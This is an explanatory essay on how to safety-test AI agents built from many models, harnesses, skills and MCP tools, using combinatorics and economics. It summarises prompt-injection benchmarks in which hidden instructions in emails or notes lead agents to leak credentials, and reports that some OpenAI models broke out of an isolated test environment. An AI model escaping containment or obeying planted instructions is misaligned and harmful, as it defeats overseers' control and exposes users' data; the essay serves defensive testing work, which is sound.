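# The Economics of Safety Testing When AI Agents Can Be Configured in Countless Ways

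## Agents assembled from parts, and who stands behind each part

An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email or changing files. Some agents come as finished products, but many are assembled by a person or firm that picks a model, the software that runs it, and tools and extras from public catalogues. Each combination of parts and settings is a configuration. Safety testing means trying an agent out to see whether it leaks data, destroys files or does other harm. The number of possible configurations grows so quickly that nobody can test more than a small fraction of them. Testing is therefore partly an economic problem, because tests cost money, somebody has to decide where to spend it, and somebody bears the loss when an untested configuration goes wrong.

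### What an agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes text in and puts text out. The model cannot send an email by itself. Software called a harness (or scaffold, in some papers) gives it the request, carries out the actions its output calls for, feeds back the results and reruns the model until the task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses.

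In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) split the harness into eight components, including memory, tool connections, standing instructions, permissions and sandboxing. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one step or session to the next. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are forbidden. Sandboxing sets hard technical limits on the files and networks the agent's software can reach. Permissions and sandboxing fail separately, though people tend to lump them together as "security". For example, an agent confined to a single folder can still delete everything in it if its permissions don't require approval for deletions.

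The choice of harness can matter a good deal. Gertler and his co-authors cite a benchmark of mobile-software tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. (There were only 50 tasks, so that is roughly one success against six, and the sixfold ratio is shakier than it sounds.)

A tool is a single operation the agent can call on, such as looking up a customer record. Most agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol website compares it to a USB-C port: one shape of plug for many devices. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, describe the steps:

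1. A software author writes a program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools.
2. The harness fetches the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a specification of the inputs the tool accepts and, usually, a description in ordinary language.
3. The harness puts this list in front of the model, along with the user's request.
4. The model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs. The harness sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

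So the model chooses tools based on names and descriptions that a stranger may have written. Even so, the standard has spread fast. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

A skill is an installable bundle of instructions and code that gives an agent an extra ability. It is usually a folder built around one text file, which starts with a name and short description, followed by instructions. The folder sometimes also contains scripts. *Harness Engineering* (2026) distinguishes skills, which package know-how, from MCP, which standardises the connection to an outside program. The study examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found some form of skills in nine.

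The model, the harness, each tool and each skill are components, and the deployer is the person or firm that puts them together and sets the agent to work. The assembly is often not very deliberate. In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 5,106 sets of skills that Claude Code would load in public software projects and personal settings folders. A team commits some skills to its shared project, each developer keeps personal ones that load everywhere, and a plugin can add a handful more. In addition, 489 projects contained a copy of a whole collection. The largest of those collections held up to 1,382 skills, and it seems unlikely that anyone read them all first. Claude Code shows the model a list of skill names and short descriptions, and loads a skill's full instructions only after the model picks it.

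### Twelve million office assistants

An imaginary small firm wants an office assistant to answer email, keep the calendar and file invoices. It has a modest menu of 4 models, 3 harnesses and 20 skills that can each be turned on or off.

Any model can go with any harness, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 pairings. One optional skill gives two possibilities, two skills give four, three give eight, and twenty give 2^20 = 1,048,576. Multiply the two numbers:

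4 × 3 × 2^20 = 12,582,912 configurations.

Testing all 12,582,912 configurations once, at one minute per test, day and night, would take almost 24 years. Adding a twenty-first optional skill doubles the count to 25,165,824, while adding a fifth model increases it by only a quarter. The count grows so quickly because of the optional skills, which are also the parts a deployer can add most casually.

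Few firms would want every mix of 20 skills, and if a firm never turns on more than five at a time, the count falls from twelve million to 260,400. Many configurations will also differ in ways that don't affect safety. For example, the choice of calendar skill probably doesn't affect how an invoice-formatting skill behaves. The twelve million figure counts configurations that could behave differently, and experiments are needed to find out how many do. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason for concern, which is that an agent holds the capabilities of all its installed skills at once. The count also leaves out permissions, memory and every tool connected through MCP, and would be far larger with them included.

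### The real catalogues

Twenty skills is also a very small selection. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, analysed more than 1.43 million publicly available skills, a total that had grown ninefold in three months. Many of these are probably copies, since 58.73% share a name with at least one other skill. But copies can become different over time, and a deployer searching by name still has to choose among them.

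Tang and colleagues provide the best count of tools. They searched 17 marketplaces and found 368,754 valid listings for 124,267 distinct MCP servers, or about three listings per server. From the source code, they extracted 1,328,233 tools. Eighteen of these send a message through Gmail. Some come from companies and others from individuals, and their last updates range from a couple of weeks to more than a year before the count. Giving the office assistant the ability to send email therefore already means choosing among eighteen tools.

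Not everything in these catalogues works. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135 and tried to connect to each. Only 48.8% completed the connection, and most of the rest never started. The sample covered one common type of server, so the rate may not apply to other types. Even if about half of all the tools failed, more than half a million would remain.

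ClawHub is the public skill catalogue for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 listings there in March, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in mid-July, though the rate of new additions was already falling by May. A later crawl in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) collected 85,130 skills. Those skills can form about 3.6 billion pairs, not counting larger combinations or the choice of model. Few of them seem to get much human attention. In June, 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, which is some evidence of limited scrutiny but only weak evidence of limited use, since people do use things without rating them.

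### Parts that change after the test

Even if somebody tested a good share of the office assistant's configurations, an update to one skill would make many of the results out of date. Half of all configurations include that skill, so 6,291,456 of them would be new, and the old results for those would describe agents that differ from the ones people are running. A new version of one of the four models would change a quarter of the total. If old and new versions of every skill stayed in use, each skill could be absent, old or new, and there would be 12 × 3^20 configurations, or about 41.8 billion.

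Updates are routine, and many are hard to notice. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a full copy of the official MCP registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 recorded versions. Of the servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed what they advertised, and 40.6% had done so silently, changing their description or destination but not their identifiers. Many of those changes are presumably harmless rewording, but it is more worrying that 370 servers kept their name while redirecting their connection to a different host. The true rate of change is unknown because the registry doesn't record the tools themselves, so changes in what a tool does don't appear there.

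Skills on the code-hosting site GitHub are in a similar state. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) found that they are actively revised, mostly through refinements and additions, but that verification and security are still underdeveloped. Changes can also come from the components a skill depends on. About 9% of the skills that Jia and colleagues analysed build on another skill, and more than 70% of the software packages they traced in two major package repositories came in through such reuse and were not mentioned in the skill that the deployer installed. A deployer can therefore leave the list of installed skills unchanged for a month and still end up with a different agent. Gertler and colleagues note that some coding agents now edit their own tools and settings, so the configuration can even change in the middle of a task.

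### Who stands behind each part

A small number of companies, the model developers, train the models that agents use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and nearly all relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Nine let the user choose among providers, and 20 supported MCP, so mixing parts is normal even in commercial products.

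Component authors write the tools, skills and harnesses. There are many of them, ranging from large firms to people who have published only one thing. *@skills* (2026) counted 138 official skills from Amazon's cloud business and 92 from Google. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) traced 6,309 skills on two marketplaces to 2,392 publishers. The median publisher had one listing, although one had 266. The sample deliberately left out the most popular skills and the unused ones. An author with one free skill has little money for testing and probably little to lose in a lawsuit.

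A platform is a registry, marketplace or host that distributes components from authors to deployers. GitHub's platform for MCP servers offers one-click installation and sorts results by stars and community activity. It launched with a curated list and a plan to let authors publish servers themselves through a linked community registry. A platform's operator sees many components but usually not the finished agent. The deployer, often the user, knows what the agent is for and what it can access, but usually knows the least about how its parts work. Staufer and colleagues describe this division of knowledge in HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use their agents, and customers cannot inspect the underlying model.

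The insurer agrees to pay for some of the losses in return for a premium, which it has to set from the outside. Third parties, such as a client whose file leaks or an employee whose records vanish, never chose a component and may not know that an agent was involved.

One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models, makes the Claude Code harness and publishes its own skills. But for most assembled agents, the roles are split among several parties, and Staufer and colleagues conclude that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". Of the 30 agents they studied, only four had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

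### Some terms from economics

Residual risk is the expected loss that remains after testing and safeguards. For example, if a house with smoke alarms has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning each year, and a fire would cause $200,000 in damage, the residual risk is $200 a year.

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. For example, a homeowner creates an externality by saving money on gutter repairs and flooding the cellar next door as a result.

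Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will pay for part of the loss. Drivers with full insurance on a rental car squeeze into parking spaces they would avoid in their own cars.

Adverse selection is the tendency of people with the highest hidden risk to buy the most insurance. People who suspect they need a crown, for example, are the most eager to buy dental insurance. If the insurer cannot tell who they are, it has to charge everyone more, and customers with good teeth start to leave.

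All of these can occur in one ordinary failure. Suppose the office assistant's mail skill is updated on Tuesday. On Wednesday, with a payroll skill also switched on, the assistant attaches the staff salary list to a message to a customer. The model developer had tested the model, the mail skill's author had tried that skill alone, the platform had scanned each skill separately, and the firm had tried out the assistant for an afternoon in the spring. Nobody had run the updated mail skill with the payroll skill. The employees on the list had no part in any of these decisions, and the firm, if insured, may have been a little less careful as a result. If nobody will ever test most configurations, who tests what, and who pays when one fails?

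## Whether combinations change an agent's safety

The office assistant's menu of 4 models, 3 harnesses and 20 skills has 27 components. If each component behaved the same way whatever else the agent contained, the firm could cover all 12,582,912 configurations with 27 tests, one per component. It could then reject any that failed and use any combination of the rest.

The trouble would come from interaction faults, failures that appear only when two or more particular settings or components are combined. Attaching the salary list to a customer's message was one such fault, since it required both the updated mail skill and the payroll skill. Researchers have looked for such effects among skills installed side by side and between models and harnesses.

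### Pairs of skills that are safe alone

Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They listed eight capabilities that a skill can give an agent, such as reading files, sending data over the network, using stored passwords or starting other programs, and ten combinations of these that they considered dangerous. The most common combination is reading private files and sending data to the internet, which together let an agent leak the files. A scanner searched each skill's code and text for signs of the eight capabilities and flagged any single skill or pair of skills that covered one of the ten combinations.

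More than half of the skills (869, or 57%) covered a dangerous combination on their own. The other 651 passed and can form 211,575 pairs, of which the scanner flagged 47,075 (22.25%). A typical flagged pair might be an expense tracker that reads files and a research helper that fetches things from the web. Checking skills one at a time can't catch these pairs, because each skill passes individually.

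Most of the flags were false alarms. Wang and colleagues designed the scanner to miss as little as possible, and it matched ordinary wording as well as code, so a skill could be flagged for a sentence saying that it did *not* need a password. To estimate how many flags were real, they sampled 200 hits, 20 for each dangerous combination. Two AI models assessed each hit, and a human auditor made the final decision. After weighting by how common each combination was, 18.2% of the hits held up (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). Only 2 of the 20 hits held up for the file-reading and network combination, which produced the most flags. There was only one auditor, who saw the models' assessments before deciding, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the interval.

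Turning this into a share of pairs takes another assumption. One pair can match several dangerous combinations (the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits), and the auditor judged hits, not pairs. If all the hits on a pair stand or fall together, the share of risky pairs is

0.2225 × 0.182 = 0.0405,

or about 4% of all pairs. If the genuine hits were instead spread as thinly as possible, with one per pair, the share would be 6.78%. If they bunch together in pairs with many hits, it would be below 4%.

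Four percent sounds small, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of skills. Someone with *k* skills has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs:

- Ten skills chosen at random from the 651 make 45 pairs, and 45 × 0.0405 is about 1.8 risky pairs.
- Twenty skills make 190 pairs, and 190 × 0.0405 is about 7.7 risky pairs.

If the office assistant's 20 skills were drawn at random and the firm switched them all on, it should expect seven or eight risky pairs, even though each skill had passed its own check.

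These are averages, and a typical installation could look quite different. The share of ten-skill installations with at least one risky pair is probably lower than the 84% or so expected if pairs were independent, because most of the flags depend on a skill that can send data out. When Wang and colleagues removed the detector for that capability, the flagged share fell by 92%. Risky pairs could therefore be concentrated in installations with several such skills, and an installation with none would have few.

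Real users install skills for the same job rather than choosing at random, and a set built around email and documents may well contain more risky pairs than a random set. But there are also reasons to expect fewer. Among skills by authors with at least five in the sample, the scanner flagged 17.95% of pairs instead of 22.25%. The calculation also assumes that all the skills run in one agent with no barriers between them, while some harnesses keep skills apart or ask the user before anything leaves the machine. For a user who never checks individual skills, risky pairs are the smaller problem, because 57% of the original sample failed that check.

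### Having the means and using them

A risky pair in this sense gives an agent the means to do harm, but whether the agent does harm depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues gave several models the same risky pairs and directly asked them to carry out a harmful sequence of steps. One Claude model completed the sequence every time, another nearly always stopped partway, and a third refused every time. Models from other companies ranged from full compliance to almost complete refusal.

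In a control, the request stayed the same and only the installed skills changed. Across six models, compliance was highest with no skills installed, at 17 of 18 trials, compared with 11 of 18 with the risky pair and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. So the risky pair didn't make the models more likely to comply.

That is substantial evidence against the idea that dangerous pairs cause dangerous behaviour, but it covers only one type of failure. In the control, the models were asked outright for something harmful and answered in text, with no tools connected. The control doesn't measure how often an agent with both skills would make a harmful mistake that nobody requested, such as the office assistant sending out the salary list, during routine use. Most deployers would probably want to know that rate. The 4% is therefore best read as the share of pairs that deserve a second look, perhaps from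 an automatic check at installation, and not as an accident rate.

### The same model in different harnesses

For models and harnesses there are direct measurements of behaviour. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same questions to six models in four ways. The baseline was a direct call, where the question goes straight to the model. The other three were simple harnesses:

- **ReAct** lets the model work in steps, with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
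- **Multi-agent** has a second copy of the model criticise the draft answer, which the first copy can then revise.
- **Map-reduce** splits the question into sub-questions, gets a separate answer to each and combines them.

The questions came from standard tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sensible refusal. Testing produced 60,112 scored answers.

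Averaged over all models and tests, 75.9% of answers were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with multi-agent. Gringras had decided in advance that a difference within two points was too small to matter, and ReAct and multi-agent both stayed within that margin. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, 7.3 points below direct calls, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Part of that fall may come from how safety was measured. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually lost the answer options when it split a question up. Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to free answers could by itself move safety scores by about 5 to 20 points on otherwise identical questions. But I wouldn't dismiss the result, because a harness that drops part of a test question might also drop part of a customer's request.

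Gringras also found that the choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of test explained 15.1%. From the harness figure alone, a firm might conclude that it could test its model once and then use any harness.

A small average change across models can mask large changes in individual models. On the sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points under map-reduce and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points, but the average change across models was only +0.4 points.

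The 0.5% figure reflects only the differences between harness averages, in which opposite changes cancel out. Suppose two models each give 60 safe answers out of 100 with direct calls, and a new harness lowers one to 45 and raises the other to 75. The average is still 60, so the harness appears to explain nothing. But a firm using the first model now gets 55 unsafe answers per hundred instead of 40, and the other model's improvement doesn't help it. Statisticians count such opposite changes separately, as an interaction between model and harness, and Gringras found overwhelming evidence of one.

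Most of the configurations had smaller effects. With ReAct and multi-agent, no model's overall score changed by as much as four points. The large changes came from map-reduce, where the overall change ranged from −15.5 points for Opus 4.6 to +0.9 for Llama 4. These were also stripped-down harnesses answering test questions, very different from an agent with access to somebody's mailbox.

Two agents built on the same model can also have similar scores but fail at quite different tasks, because the differences cancel out in the total. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared two harnesses for the same Qwen model on 570 tasks. The success rates were close, but 75 tasks succeeded only in the first harness and 59 only in the second. The paper measured task success, not safety, and some of these 134 differences would probably have changed on a rerun of the same harness.

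### Testing the premise on agents under attack

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) used three full agent harnesses, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes. Each of its 128 cases gives the agent an ordinary job and hides an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read along the way, such as an email, a setup guide or a stored note. The attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Across 14 configurations, with three runs of every case, the success rate ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%.

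Four of the models ran in all three harnesses. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded (lower is safer), with simple averages added.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 37.3 | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 12.6 | 23.8 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 65.6 | 67.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 26.8 | 14.8 | 24.3 |
| Average | 55.2 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 43.5 |

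If models and harnesses didn't interact, the averages would be enough to predict every other number in the table. GLM-5.2 is about 13 points safer than the overall average and OpenClaw is about 12 points less safe, so GLM-5.2 on OpenClaw should score about 42%. It scored 54.7%. MiniMax M3 on Nanobot should score 14% but scored 26.8%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Hermes should score 51% but scored 65.4%. The standard deviation between repeat runs was at most 4.5 points, so gaps of 13 or 14 points are hard to explain by chance. The predictions for Kimi K2.6, however, are within about two points in all three harnesses. Testing parts alone therefore works well for some configurations and badly for others, and the averages don't indicate which.

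MiniMax M3 is the safest of the four models on OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 is the safest on Nanobot. A firm that chose the safest model in OpenClaw tests and then deployed it on Nanobot would be using MiniMax M3, with more than twice the attack success rate of GLM-5.2.

Bai and colleagues suspect that the harnesses differ in how they present an instruction's source and who authorised it. In one case, GLM-5.2 gave away newly changed credentials on OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request on Nanobot. They add that individual runs like these don't establish the cause.

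Attacks might exaggerate the effect of a harness, so an experiment with ordinary customers is useful. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four models in five harnesses in a simulated bank, with 3,120 conversations in total. The harness averages differed little, ranging from 87.3% to 92.1% of cases handled correctly. But one Qwen model ranked first of the four, at 93.6%, when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions, and last, at 82.1%, when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of being given them all. One of the DeepSeek models varied by only 1.9 points across harnesses. The test for an interaction between model and harness fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so this evidence is only suggestive.

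In Huyut's experiment, the models also had a fault that did not depend on the combination. They often got dates wrong in every harness, for instance when working out whether a customer was still within the 14 days allowed for withdrawing from a loan. A firm could discover that problem by testing the model in the cheapest harness.

### A hundredfold difference at OpenAI

OpenAI reports a much larger effect in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to the company, a model's tendency to compromise computer systems during a task can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and standing instructions used in production. OpenAI measured this with an evaluation it built after some of its models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026.

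OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the experiments as preliminary. The baseline had the lighter, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when evaluating research models, so the harness and the instructions changed together and their effects can't be separated. "Can fall" also doesn't specify how often it falls that far. Gertler and colleagues warn against treating a developer's result on one evaluation as a general safety multiplier, which seems right. But even a tenfold reduction would be much larger than the largest harness effect in the HarnessRisk table, a 4.3-fold difference in GLM-5.2's rate.

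If the result holds up, testing a model in a minimal harness can make the finished product look far more dangerous than it is. The opposite error is more worrying for people who assemble their own agents. A deployer who reads a reassuring report about a commercial product and then puts the same model in a different harness may lose most of the product's protection.

### How much depends on the model

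There is a serious case that the model matters most and that the attention to harnesses is misplaced. *ActBench* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in one harness and found attack success rates from 10.1% to 94.4%. With one model in six harnesses, the range was only 73.7% to 94.4%. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared two models in the Codex harness that each passed 97.2% of the ordinary tasks, and their attack success rates differed by 39.3 points. Results on capability look similar. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores spanned 16.8 points across twelve models and 4.9 points across five harnesses. Huyut also mentions a study of coding agents that found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three different frameworks.

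Some of these comparisons are uneven. Fifteen models will usually cover a wider range than six harnesses because there are more of them. Yao and colleagues also appear to have compared harnesses on the most vulnerable of the fifteen models, since 94.4% is the top of both ranges. If nearly every attack succeeds against a model, changing the harness may not help much, and a more resistant model might have shown larger differences. *V³AST-Bench* is consistent with this, as its harnesses affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

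The HarnessRisk table offers a fairer comparison, with four models and three harnesses. The model averages range from 24% to 67%, and the harness averages from 33% to 55%. In a standard breakdown of the variation among the twelve results, the model accounts for about two-thirds, the harness for a little under a fifth, and particular pairings for the remaining sixth or so. Twelve results from one benchmark are limited evidence, and other models or attacks would give different shares. But these shares fit the rest of the evidence reasonably well. The model is the most important single choice, so a firm that can afford only one comparison should compare models.

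The firm should test more than this if it can afford to. Gringras concludes that testing each configuration is the minimum, and this is often practical for models and harnesses. The office assistant has only 12 pairings of model and harness, and the firm could narrow these to two or three good candidates before testing those thoroughly.

Skills are much harder because there are so many of them and the evidence about them is weaker. None of these experiments varied the model, the harness and the skills together, and the 4% figure for risky pairs counts dangerous capabilities, not accidents. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on how many components it usually takes to produce a failure. In older software, most failures involved only one or two settings. If agents are similar, the firm could try each of the 190 pairs of skills in each of the 12 pairings of model and harness, a total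 of 2,280 combinations. At one minute each, that would take 38 hours instead of almost 24 years.

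## Covering combinations with few tests

The plan of 2,280 tests is wasteful because it tries each pair of skills separately. An assistant with ten skills switched on contains 45 pairs, and one run might try them all. Software testers have used this idea for decades. A covering array is a small set of test configurations in which every combination of *t* settings appears at least once, where the tester chooses *t*. With *t* = 2, the array contains every pair, and testers call the method pairwise testing.

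### Ten tests for 72 platforms

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), start with a program that has to run on many kinds of computer. There are three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 72 platforms. These ten contain every pair:

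| Test | Operating system | Browser | Protocol | Processor | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Windows XP | Explorer | IPv4 | Intel | MySQL |
| 2 | Windows XP | Firefox | IPv6 | AMD | Sybase |
| 3 | Windows XP | Explorer | IPv6 | Intel | Oracle |
| 4 | OS X | Firefox | IPv4 | AMD | MySQL |
| 5 | OS X | Explorer | IPv4 | Intel | Sybase |
| 6 | OS X | Firefox | IPv4 | Intel | Oracle |
| 7 | Linux | Explorer | IPv6 | AMD | MySQL |
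| 8 | Linux | Firefox | IPv4 | Intel | Sybase |
| 9 | Linux | Firefox | IPv4 | AMD | Oracle |
| 10 | OS X | Firefox | IPv6 | AMD | Oracle |

Every combination of values from any two columns appears in at least one test. For example, Linux appears with Oracle in test 9, and Firefox appears with IPv6 in tests 2 and 10. There are 57 such pairs of values. Each test contains ten pairs, so ten tests contain 100, counting repeats. Covering every pair takes at least nine tests, because the three operating systems and three databases form nine pairs and each test can include only one of them.

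These tests can still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. For example, no test in the table combines Windows XP, Firefox and Oracle. Covering every combination of three settings takes 18 tests, every combination of four takes 36, and every combination of all five takes the full 72.

Some combinations are also impossible. Internet Explorer doesn't run on Linux or OS X in this example, so nobody can run tests 5 and 7. Deleting them would lose Linux with IPv6, which appears only in test 7. A tool that accounts for the restriction can rearrange the set, which then needs only nine tests. Agents have similar restrictions, such as a skill that works in only one harness. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, point out that forbidden pairs turn an easy problem into an NP-hard one, so no known method finds the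 smallest set quickly in every large case. But a firm can usually accept a few more tests than the minimum.

### How the number of tests grows

The number of tests in a covering array is roughly proportional to

*v*^*t* × log *n*

where *n* is the number of settings, *v* is the number of values each setting can take, and *t* is the number of settings that must appear together in every combination.

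The *v*^*t* part appears because any *t* settings have *v*^*t* combinations of values, and each test can cover only one of them. With ten values per setting and *t* = 4, that means at least 10,000 tests. The number of settings matters much less, because the firm can usually vary an extra setting within tests it is already running. A panel of 34 on/off switches has about 17 billion positions, but 33 tests cover every combination of positions for any three switches, and 85 tests do so for any four.

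Kuhn, Kacker and Lei also work through the example of a smartphone app that must work under nine phone settings, such as screen size and keyboard type. These settings form 172,800 configurations. At 15 minutes each, testing them all would take about 24 staff-years.

| What the tests cover | Tests | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 29 | 7 |
| Every triple | 137 | 34 |
| Every combination of four | 625 | 156 |
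| Every combination of five | 2,532 | 633 |
| Every combination of six | 9,168 | 2,292 |
| Every configuration | 172,800 | 43,200 |

Raising *t* by one multiplies the work by about four or five, so a tester would want the smallest *t* that catches the failures. The last few pairs also take many tests to cover. On 100 randomly generated problems, *SeqTG* (2026) found that two standard tools used about 40% of their tests to cover the final 10% of pairs.

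Twelve tests, with an average of ten skills switched on in each, can cover every pair of settings among the office assistant's 12,582,912 configurations. Each of its 12 pairings of model and harness needs one test, and those same tests can cover all the other pairs. Serra and colleagues prove a rule that makes this easy to check. If each skill is on in exactly half of an even number of tests, and no two skills have identical or exactly opposite patterns, then every pair of skills appears in all four forms (both on, both off, and each on without the other). For 12 tests, 189 such patterns also have the skill both on and off with each model and each harness. The firm needs only 20 of them, one for each skill, so it could add a twenty-first skill without adding any tests.

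Like the plan of 2,280 tests, a covering array can also try every pair of skills in every pairing of model and harness. According to a formula in Serra and colleagues, *N* tests can cover all pairs of up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) on/off settings, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a* and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Seven tests are enough for 15 skills and eight for 35. The firm therefore needs eight tests in each of the 12 pairings, or 96 in total, which would take 96 minutes instead of 38 hours. (The counts for the office assistant are simple arithmetic and don't come from a published study.)

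### How many settings a failure needs

All this helps only if failures depend on few settings. The main evidence for this is a pattern that NIST researchers call the interaction rule. One or two settings trigger most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures by number of settings for six types of software, using data that Kuhn and colleagues compiled.

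| Software | One setting | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA scientific database | 67 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 5 |

No failure in any of these systems required a combination of more than six settings. But pairwise testing would have missed 3% of the failures in medical devices and 47% of those in the collision-avoidance software, so the rule doesn't justify testing only pairs in every system.

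The data are old, from original studies that NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* dates to between 1999 and 2004. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, took the NASA figures from 329 error reports written while the database was in development. The browser and server were early versions of Mozilla and Apache. The medical figures come from 15 years of US recalls, but only 109 of 342 recall reports had enough detail to count the conditions. Researchers planted the faults in the collision-avoidance software.

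Error reports probably under-represent faults that need many settings at once. A fault that needs ten will hardly ever occur, and the person who sees it may not be able to reproduce it. However, some browser and server reports didn't make clear which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful ones, so a few of the highest numbers may be too high.

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest why the rule might hold. Programs branch by checking a condition to decide what to do next. In aircraft software, 74.1% of 7,685 branching conditions involved a single variable and 98.2% involved at most three. If code rarely checks more than three variables at once, few faults should depend on more than three. This explanation doesn't carry over well to agents. The harness is ordinary code, but a language model doesn't work through branches that each check two or three variables, and any part of its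 input text can affect what it does next.

A closer comparison is NASA's Remote Agent, an early AI system that planned operations on the Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Pairwise tests caught over 80% of the flaws in its ability to find a correct plan, but only about half of the flaws in its engine and interfaces. Remote Agent was a rule-based system, very different from a language model, and nobody measured how many settings had to combine to trigger the missed flaws. Still, the result suggests that a firm shouldn't count on pairwise tests catching 97% of failures just because they would have done so for medical devices.

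### Covering 651 skills

The 651 skills that passed Wang and colleagues' individual check form 211,575 pairs. By the formula above, 12 tests can cover 462 on/off settings and 13 can cover 792, so 13 tests would be enough to cover every on/off combination of each pair. Twenty would be enough for all 85,130 skills in the largest crawl of ClawHub.

These tests would be nearly useless. In the standard construction, one of the 13 configurations switches on all 651 skills, and the other 12 switch on about 271 each. For all of ClawHub, a typical test would have more than 40,000 skills on. Few people run agents with that many skills, and a harness might not be able to fit all the skill descriptions in the model's context.

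One failure can also hide another. If a faulty skill makes the agent stop at the first step, the tester learns nothing about the thousands of other pairs the run was meant to cover. If the agent leaks a file, the tester has to work out which of 271 skills were involved. Those skills form 36,585 pairs, and at the rough 4% rate from the skill-pair study, about 1,500 of them would be worth checking.

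An agent can also have two skills installed without using them together. An agent with 271 skills may load three of them for a given task. A test that installs the mail and payroll skills but only asks about the weather therefore doesn't test that pair. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) assigns risk to a path, which is the sequence of skills an agent follows for a particular task. The risk depends on how likely the agent is to take that path and how much harm would follow.

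A more realistic test would hold about ten skills and give the agent a task that could involve all of them. The minimum number of tests then follows from counting. This is simple arithmetic too, not a published result:

- Each test contains 45 pairs. Covering all pairs takes at least 211,575 / 45 = 4,701.7, so 4,702 tests.
- Ten skills contain 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples, and 651 skills form 651 × 650 × 649 / 6 = 45,770,725. Covering all triples takes at least 45,770,725 / 120 = 381,422.7, so 381,423 tests.

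At one minute per test, covering the pairs would take a little over three days and covering the triples would take 265 days. These figures are for one model and harness, so 12 model-harness pairings would take 12 times as long. The true minimums are somewhat higher because some overlap between the sets of ten is unavoidable.

The number of tests grows much faster when each test can include only ten skills. In an ordinary covering array, each test gets bigger as the menu gets longer, so the number of tests grows only logarithmically. A ten-skill test covers 45 pairs however long the menu is, so doubling the number of skills roughly quadruples the number of tests. Covering every pair in ClawHub would take at least 80 million tests, or about 153 years at one minute each. But a firm that approves only fifty skills has 1,225 pairs to cover, which would take at least 28 tests.

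### Why agents are harder to test than software

These counts assume that one run per configuration is enough, but an agent can behave differently each time it does the same task. If a pair of skills causes a leak in one run out of ten, a single test will miss it nine times out of ten. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) also note in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that testing each combination once may not be enough for machine learning in general.

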